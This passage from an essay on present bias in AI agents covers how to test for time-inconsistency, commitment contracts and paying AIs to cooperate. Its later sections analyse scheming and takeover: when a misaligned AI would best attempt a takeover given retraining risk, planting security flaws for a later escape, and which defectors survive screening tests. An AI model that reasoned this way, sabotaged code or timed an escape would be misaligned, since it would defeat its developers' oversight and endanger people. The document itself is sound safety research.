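Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, which requires an assumption about how the agent turns rewards into actions. Skalse and Abate considered the naive, sophisticated and plan-keeping agents from their gym example. They let each agent choose partly at random, with better actions more likely. They then asked what an observer could learn about the rewards from unlimited data if the observer knew the task, the agent's type, its discount function and the exact probability of each action.

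Even this observer can't fully recover the rewards. In almost any task that is certain to end, whatever the agent's true rewards are, some other set of rewards would produce the same behaviour. But an agent with a different discount function would behave differently under one set than under the other, unless the two discount functions give the same weight to a reward one step away.

Suppose an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t) can take a reward of 16 now or wait. Waiting might bring a reward of 30 tomorrow, which is worth 15 to the agent today, or it might be pleasant in itself, worth 15 immediately and nothing tomorrow. The agent behaves identically in both cases, including how often it chooses the worse option. But an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 should wait in the first case, where waiting is worth 27, and take the 16 in the second.

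Skalse and Abate assumed that the observer already knows the discount function. If the observer doesn't, the same kind of ambiguity affects discounting. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 that expects 16.7 tomorrow also values waiting at 15, so its choices on Tuesday would look like those of the hyperbolic agent that expects 30.

Observers can learn more by making stronger assumptions. Schultheis and colleagues developed a method to estimate the parameters of a discount function from a series of decisions, and applied it to two simulated problems. But the agents in their model update their estimates of risk as they survive, so they keep to their plans even when their discount function is hyperbolic. Finding that such an agent discounts hyperbolically would not show that it was present-biased.

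An experimenter can also tell the two agents apart by asking them to choose earlier, because their Monday plans differ even though they behave identically on Tuesday. On Monday, the exponential discounter values the 16 at 14.4 and the 16.7 at 13.5, so it already plans to take the 16. The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 30.

### Asking for the same decision twice

The most decisive test is to have the agent decide in advance, let time pass, and then offer it the same choice again with no new information. Halevy did this with first-year economics students, who chose between $100 in week 4 and amounts from $99 to $110 in week 5, once in advance and again in week 4. A student was time-inconsistent if the lowest week 5 payment they would accept changed between the two decisions.

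Two details of Halevy's design matter for AI agents. The students knew that the early and late decisions were equally likely to count, so they had a reason to take both seriously. Halevy also hid their earlier answers when they chose again, because some might have repeated those answers just to appear consistent.

The random payment let students reduce their risk by giving the same answer twice, so Halevy ran a second version with 59 other students. They did not know in advance that they would face the choice again, and only their later decision counted. The results were similar.

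Halevy also tried to prevent students from changing their answers for other reasons. A student who doubted the later payment would arrive might take the $100 without being present-biased, so the experimenters met students in their regular classes, and some students saw others receive their money. But he could not stop students from unexpectedly running short of cash. An AI agent's circumstances can also change unexpectedly, for example if it learns that its developer plans to replace it.

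A test of an AI agent should make the early decision binding at least some of the time. Suppose a strategic agent would gain 80 by defecting and values continued cooperation at 60, and its early and later decisions are equally likely to count. If it chooses "refuse" in advance and "take" on the day, it gets 70 on average. If it chooses "take" both times, it gets 80, so lying in advance lowers its average payoff by 10. A present-biased agent, by contrast, would want its early refusal to count.

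This test works only if researchers let the agent have the gain when it asks for it. If they withdrew the offer after an honest answer, the strategic agent would get 60 by being honest and 70 by lying. Researchers can therefore use harmless gains, such as extra computing time, but not the harmful ones that worry them most. A strategic agent might also recognise the test and refuse harmless gains to protect its reputation.

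Repeating the test helps rule out noise. Suppose an agent always prefers to refuse but gives the opposite answer 10 percent of the time. It would switch from refusing to taking in 9 percent of trials, and from taking to refusing in another 9 percent. A present-biased agent with the same error rate would switch from refusing to taking in 81 percent of trials and in the other direction in only 1 percent. Errors may be more common on one date than the other, so researchers should also check whether the agent's usual answer changes.

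### Adapting the test to agents without memory

The students in Halevy's experiment actually waited four weeks between their choices. For a language model that starts afresh in every session, elapsed time appears only as text in the prompt, so a real wait between sessions would normally add nothing.

Researchers can test such a model with two prompts that describe the same history and the same dated rewards and differ only in the current date. In the Monday example, the first prompt would set the date as Monday and the second as Tuesday, and both would offer 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. The second prompt should also state that nothing else has changed, so that the model doesn't infer that the later reward has become riskier.

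A useful check is to move every date in both prompts forward by a month. The model's answers should stay the same, because the delays haven't changed. If the answers change, the model may be responding to the particular dates rather than to the delay before each reward. Even a clear reversal in these prompts would show only how the model responds to a description of time passing.

Researchers can run a more realistic test on an agent that keeps a record of its work. They can let it work for days after its early decision and then offer the choice again. Unlike Halevy, they can copy the agent just before the second choice and run many copies. Some could keep the early decision in their records, while others could have only that decision deleted.

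Halevy noted that a student who remembered an earlier choice might use the memory as an internal commitment device, and that his method would classify this student as consistent. Researchers could measure this effect in an AI agent by comparing copies that can see its earlier decision with copies that can't. If only the copies that saw the decision refused the gain, the agent's consistency would depend on its record, and it might defect if its software shortened the record to save space and left the decision out.

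### Paying to remove a temptation

A sophisticated present-biased agent has a reason to pay for a way to bind itself to its current plan, which a consistent agent doesn't need. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the plan to join and exercise is worth 1 at the start, so the sophisticated agent would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced it to exercise. The naive and plan-keeping agents expect to exercise anyway, so neither would pay.

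Researchers could offer an AI agent a similar contract before a temptation arrives. Suppose the present-biased agent in the cooperation model will have one chance to gain 80 next week. If it is sophisticated, it would give up as much as 11.9 today to make that gain unavailable. A consistent agent that planned to refuse the gain would normally give up nothing, and one that planned to take it would give up something to keep the option open.

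A consistent agent that knows it makes mistakes may also want a restriction, to protect it from them. If such an agent had δ = 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of taking the 80 by accident, avoiding this would be worth only about 0.2 to it. Willingness to give up 10 for the restriction would therefore be much better evidence of present bias than willingness to accept it without giving up anything.

An agent may also accept restrictions to please people. A language model might agree to any offer that sounded safe, and a strategic agent might give something up for a restriction it knew how to escape. Researchers could offer some agents a contract that forced them to take the gain, to see whether they accept anything presented as a commitment. They could also vary whether the agent expects people to learn of its decision, since an agent that gives something up only when it expects people to find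 out is probably trying to win their trust.

An agent that doesn't seek commitment may still be present-biased, because a naive agent doesn't foresee its own inconsistency and so wouldn't seek commitment either. This seriously limits the test, because in the cooperation model mainly naive agents held back for a long time and then suddenly defected. The test is better at finding agents that understand their own inconsistency.

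### Predicting a reversal from a fitted curve

It would be quicker to estimate an agent's discount function from a questionnaire and calculate when its preferences should reverse. Glautier and colleagues (2022) tried this with people in a preregistered study, *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone*.

They first asked people to make hypothetical choices between various sums now and either £820 or £1,000 after delays of up to two years. From the answers, they estimated separate discount rates for the two amounts, because people often discount smaller sums more steeply. With two rates, even exponential discounting can produce reversals. Suppose someone discounts £820 by 2 percent a month and £1,000 by 1 percent. He would take £820 now over £1,000 in 24 months, which is worth £786 to him. If both payments were 24 months further away, they would be worth £505 and £617, so he would plan to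 wait.

Glautier and colleagues then used each person's discount rates to find delays at which that person should reverse their preference. For example, they asked whether someone would prefer £820 after a delay or £1,000 after a longer one, then made both payments earlier so that the £820 was immediate. They did this separately for the hyperbolic and exponential models.

Of the 107 people in the analysis, very few reversed their preference where either model predicted they would. In the great majority of cases, people chose the £820 both times. Erratic preferences don't explain this, because the researchers had already excluded 89 of the 282 people who completed the first stage, whose valuations did not fall regularly with delay. They also excluded 84 who did not discount the smaller sum more steeply.

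The models did better where they predicted no reversal. People mostly waited both times when the models predicted they would, and mostly took the smaller sum both times when the models predicted that. Glautier and colleagues therefore suspect that reversals would have appeared at delays in between. The models may have erred because they had to extrapolate from delays averaging 4.3 months in the first stage to delays averaging 54.4 months in the second.

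An exponential model with one discount rate fitted the combined data best, but the hyperbolic model better predicted most people's second-stage choices. Both stages took place in one session of about 15 minutes, so the study tested whether people's answers changed with delay, not whether they later abandoned a plan.

The same problem could arise with AI agents. Even if GPT-4o's smooth hyperbolic curve for hypothetical money accurately described its preferences over five years, the curve might not predict which gains would lead an agent to abandon a plan, or when. Researchers would need to test the agent with gains and delays close to those it will face in use.

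## Whether present bias would undo an AI's reasons to cooperate with humans

Restraint through dependence is the idea that a misaligned AI would avoid harming people while it still needs them for power, chips and repairs. The research group AI Impacts argues for this reason that an AI that killed all humans might doom itself. The dependence could last a long time, because to do without people, AI systems would have to repair their own hardware, keep power plants running, mine quartz and turn it into chips. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* describes this self-sufficiency as a fairly late milestone.

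The argument works only if the AI needs people, would lose more than it gained by harming them, and has goals that reach far enough ahead for that loss to matter. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument would be irrelevant to an AI without long-term goals. The AI must also act on those goals every time it gets a chance to defect, and present bias could make this last condition fail. The agent in the cooperation model ranked continued cooperation above a gain of 80, but took the 80 once it was immediate.

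Present bias also weakens an AI's reasons to wait for a better chance to rebel. Suppose an AI expects a takeover in 100 weeks that would be worth 500 to it, leaving aside the weekly benefits of cooperation. With δ = 0.99, the takeover is worth 183 today to a consistent agent and 110 to an agent with β = 0.6. If both could gain 150 immediately by doing something that would expose them, only the present-biased agent would do it, although a week earlier it too would have planned to wait.

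### Other reasons to act early

An AI whose goals end with the episode may defect early without being time-inconsistent. *Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Carlsmith (2023), compares AIs that seek only reward in the current episode with schemers, which perform well in training in order to gain power later. If no takeover could succeed for six months and its episodes are shorter than that, a reward-seeker has no reason to support one. It would even report other AIs' plans if that earned it more reward. But it also has little reason to fear what happens after the episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that such an AI might seize control of its reward without much concern about getting caught, because the current episode is its only chance. Like any agent with a fixed end date, it could have planned this from the start.

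How dangerous such an AI is depends on what it treats as an episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share a reward, which may not match a single conversation or task. An AI rewarded after one short task would have little chance of taking over the world before the episode ended, but one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might have enough time.

Developers can also misjudge where an episode ends. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which each day counted as an episode. Each day, the agent could either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. One standard training method taught agents to take the 1. Another was supposed to ignore reward in later episodes, but with some settings it produced agents that gave the 10 almost 90 percent of the time.

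An AI with longer-term goals might act early because it expects its developers to retrain or replace it. *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI would have to weigh the risk of its goals changing against its growing chance of a successful takeover. Suppose its chance of success is 10 percent now and rises by one percentage point a week, while retraining has a 2 percent chance of removing its goals each week. The AI does best to wait about 40 weeks, when an attempt would have a 50 percent chance of success. If the weekly risk were 5 percent, it would do best to wait only about ten weeks, when its chance would be 20 percent. The essay concludes that the first takeover attempt may come from a weaker AI than people expect, and be easier to defeat.

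Waiting makes even less sense for an AI that will never get a good chance itself. Carlsmith imagines that GPT-6 cannot escape from its developers but GPT-8 will be able to. GPT-6 gains from GPT-8's escape only if GPT-8 has similar goals, either by default or because GPT-6 influenced its training.

Readers of *Can the AI afford to wait?* disagreed about whether early AIs would make this calculation well. One reader expected some AIs to break out too soon and others to wait too long. Another thought that any AI with a real chance of taking over would be fairly rational. The first replied that an AI might reason well about the world but still handle its relationship to its future selves badly. Present bias would be an example of this.

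A time-consistent AI may also act early because it gets a rare and valuable opportunity, such as access to an unguarded computer system that its developers will soon secure. The AI's goals determine how valuable the opportunity must be. In Carlsmith's example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might pass up making a dozen now for a small chance of making 10^70 after a takeover, while an AI that mainly wants there to be at least one paperclip would probably make the dozen.

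The right response depends on why an AI might defect. A credible promise to preserve its goals would give an AI that fears retraining a reason to wait. The same promise would do little to deter an AI whose goals end with the episode, and a present-biased AI might accept it and still defect when an immediate gain became available.

### Why present bias could delay a takeover

A takeover would probably require a lot of work before the AI gained anything from it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that an AI would need robotic infrastructure on the scale of the world economy, built by robots that build more robots. A present-biased agent tends to put off projects that require effort early and bring rewards late, so it might never start a takeover.

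Even if an attempt had no early downsides, present bias would make it happen sooner only if success brought an immediate reward. Suppose the AI whose best plan is to wait 40 weeks for a 50 percent chance of success is naive, with β = 0.6 and no other discounting. If the reward were immediate, it would make its attempt in week 5, with a 15 percent chance. If the reward came later, β would reduce the value of attempting now and of attempting in the future by the same factor, so the AI would wait the full 40 weeks.

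A present-biased AI would therefore be more likely to take what it can get immediately than to carry out a long plan. Its defections would tend to be smaller, earlier and easier to see than those of a patient schemer. Carlsmith explains that catching a schemer hiding its abilities or planting flaws in software would help people, because they could show others a real example and study how it arose. He thinks schemers might therefore wait to misbehave until they were extremely confident of success. A present-biased schemer would give less weight to the future consequences of exposure, so it might reveal itself sooner.

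A present-biased AI might also be easier to detect with what Redwood Research calls an honest test. In one version, developers give an AI full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container and watch what it does. An AI that wants reward now should maximize its reward, even if it knows that developers may then decide not to deploy it. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might decline the offer in the hope of gaining much more power later. Present bias would make a schemer more likely to accept, if it trusted the offer and wanted what was in the container.

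Present bias would not prevent sabotage that sacrifices almost no reward. Carlsmith worries about AIs that insert security flaws into a developer's code to help with a later escape. Redwood Research thinks that even a weak desire for long-term power could lead to such behaviour, because the AI might give up very little reward. Suppose an AI with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 would lose 0.1 units of utility now by planting a flaw and gain 1 unit in three months. It would value the later gain at about 0.5 now, so it would plant the flaw.

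Present bias is also a weaker obstacle to a project that the agent can do in steps, as noted earlier. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, calculated how much weaker for an agent that can give up but cannot postpone a step. If a project costs c in total, pays r at the end and can be divided into k steps in the best possible way, the agent finishes it if

β ≥ 1 − (1 − c/r)^(1/k).

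For a project that costs 80 and pays 100, β must be at least 0.80 if there is only one step, 0.55 if there are two, and 0.28 if there are five. The best two-step division puts a cost of about 25 in the first step and 55 in the second.

### Why early warnings may not be enough

The reassuring argument is weaker if developers run many copies of the same AI. In the cooperation model, the present-biased agent takes about 1.8 percent of its opportunities to defect. If 1,000 copies each had one opportunity a week, we should expect about 18 to defect in the first week. People would get a warning quickly, but several copies might do serious damage before anyone could respond.

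A defection may also do much more damage than the agent gains from it. The model measures a defection by the agent's gain, so one that is small in the model could be a disaster for people. For example, an agent that deletes a hospital's only backup to free up storage gains only a slightly easier task.

Developers might also respond to warnings in a way that makes misalignment harder to detect. Redwood Research describes a developer whose AI is visibly misaligned and who faces strong competition. The developer can deploy the AI anyway, train it further until the warning signs disappear, or fall behind. Training against the signs may produce an AI that hides its reward-seeking, or one that avoids getting caught because it wants above all to keep its influence.

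Something similar could happen with present bias. Suppose developers give each AI 20 opportunities to defect and discard any AI that takes one. In the cooperation model, a sophisticated agent that cannot commit itself has about a 4 percent chance of passing, while a naive agent has about a 70 percent chance. The test would remove most of the agents that defect early and keep most of those that defect much later.

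Developers could accidentally end an AI's procrastination. The naive agent described earlier kept postponing a worthwhile plan because starting next week always looked better. If its developers announced that they would replace it before next week, it could no longer wait, so it would start now. Announcing a shutdown date could therefore make an agent more dangerous, even one that had failed to act for months.

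### Paying an AI to keep cooperating

Some researchers have proposed paying misaligned AIs to cooperate. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, the AIs are too weak to have a good chance of taking over and expect more capable successors to replace them. Developers would donate money to a foundation that represents the AIs' interests. In return, the AIs might reveal that they are misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research or report security flaws.

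Most of the money would stay in escrow until society was stable and people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Redwood Research acknowledges that this delay is a problem if the AI has a high discount rate. It recommends immediate payment, partly to build trust, when an AI can show right away that its behaviour has improved.

Present bias could also lead an AI to sincerely accept a deal and later break it. Suppose the agent in the cooperation model can take an immediate gain of 80. Cooperation is worth 60.4 to it at that moment, so to keep it cooperating, people must offer something extra that it values at 19.6 or more.

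| When the extra payment arrives | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 19.6 |
| In one week | 33.0 |
| In one year | 55.1 |
| In five years | 446 |

With beta-delta weights, delaying the payment by one week raises the price by more than two thirds, but each further week adds only about 1 percent, so paying at the moment of temptation helps most. With hyperbolic weights, any reduction in delay can help. If the weight on a payment t days away is 1/(1 + t), a payment tomorrow keeps half its value, while a payment in a week keeps an eighth.

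People often won't know when an AI is facing a temptation, so it is hard to pay the AI at that moment. A regular wage avoids this problem. Raising the agent's weekly benefit by a third would raise its threshold for defecting from 60.4 to 80.5, so it would refuse the 80 whenever the opportunity arose. This costs more than a single well-timed payment because the agent discounts most of its future wages by β, but it also protects against later temptations.

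*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs so that each additional dollar matters less to them. Such an AI might prefer a modest payment to a risky attempt to seize everything. In the paper's main example, an AI prefers a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 to a 50 percent chance of taking over. If it discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, wages with a present value of $394 come to only about 10 cents a day.

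Forethought's calculation assumes ordinary discounting. If the AI also had β = 0.6, future wages with a value of $394 would be worth only about $236 to it, and it would prefer to rebel. The wage would have to rise by two thirds to prevent this, but would still be less than 20 cents a day. Forethought already recommends paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, partly in case developers have misjudged the AI, and this would easily cover a present bias of that size. The bias would therefore be cheap to offset in this kind of AI, provided that the AI's attitude to risk carried over from small gambles in training to a real chance of takeover.

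Forethought warns that an AI made too risk-averse might steal $10 that it was almost sure to get instead of waiting for a larger but less certain payment. Someone investigating the theft could easily mistake this risk aversion for present bias. To tell the two apart, the investigator could change how soon the $10 was available without changing how likely the AI was to get it.

The right form of payment also depends on the work. Forethought suggests a prompt lump sum for a single act, such as revealing misalignment, and wages for continuing work. It suggests a much later payment for work that people cannot yet evaluate, such as research on aligning more powerful AIs. Delaying the $394 payment by five years raises it to about $633 in Forethought's example, and a β of 0.6 would raise it to about $1,055. Forethought also suggests investigating parts of the work in depth and having another AI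 criticise the work in a debate. If these methods gave reliable results quickly, developers could pay some of the money sooner.

It is also unclear what would count as immediate for an AI. Carlsmith points out that AIs may measure time in steps or in words processed instead of hours and days. At 100 tokens a second, the rate in Forethought's example, an AI would write about 8.6 million tokens in a day. If only its next action counted as the present, even a payment that evening would be a delayed reward.

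### Removing tempting options

People can also change the choices an AI faces. Kleinberg and Oren developed the task-network model that Belova and colleagues later used, in which the agent counts only the effort of the next step in full and multiplies everything later by β. A designer can remove links or tasks to help the agent reach its goal.

In their main example, a student with β = 0.5 must complete two projects during a three-week course. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16. At the start, she plans to do nothing in the first week and one project in each of the other two.

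In the second week, she perceives the effort of doing one project now and another next week as 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. She perceives the effort of doing neither project now and both next week as 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, so she waits. In the final week, both projects would take 9 units of effort, but she values the reward at only 8, so she drops the course.

The instructor can prevent this by requiring one project by the end of the second week. The student can no longer leave both until last, so she does one in the second week and the other in the third. A consistent agent would never benefit from having fewer options in this way.

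A small early reward would also work. If the student received slightly more than 1 for finishing one project by the end of the second week, she would do it then. If the instructor raised only the final reward, it would take an increase of 2 to get her to finish. Kleinberg and Oren left the best placement of intermediate rewards as an open problem, which *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) took up. They also warned that a designer could exploit an agent by offering rewards on paths it would plan to take but never finish.

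Removing options can also stop a present-biased agent from reaching its goal. Kleinberg and Oren constructed a network in which the agent starts only because it expects to take a path that it later rejects as too much effort. It then reaches the goal by another route. If the designer removes the path that the agent never completes, the agent doesn't start.

Belova and colleagues give an example closer to software development. Bob, an engineer with β = 0.5, plans to skip an important evaluation while building an AI agent. His manager removes the shortcut he intended to use, but he chooses another route that also skips the evaluation. She then uses his inconsistency to get the work done by adding a low-effort link from that second route to the evaluation. Bob sets out intending to skip the evaluation, but does it because the new link looks easier once he reaches it. Belova and colleagues also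 proved that finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard even for some simple networks.

Removing a tempting option might mean denying an AI agent access to money, passwords or its own reward system. Unlike a distant payment, this works whether the agent is present-biased, consistent or strategic, since it can't take a gain it has no access to. A sophisticated present-biased agent might welcome the restriction. But developers can remove only the options they know about, and a capable agent may find others. Kleinberg and Oren also assume a naive agent, so a sophisticated one might respond differently to the same network.
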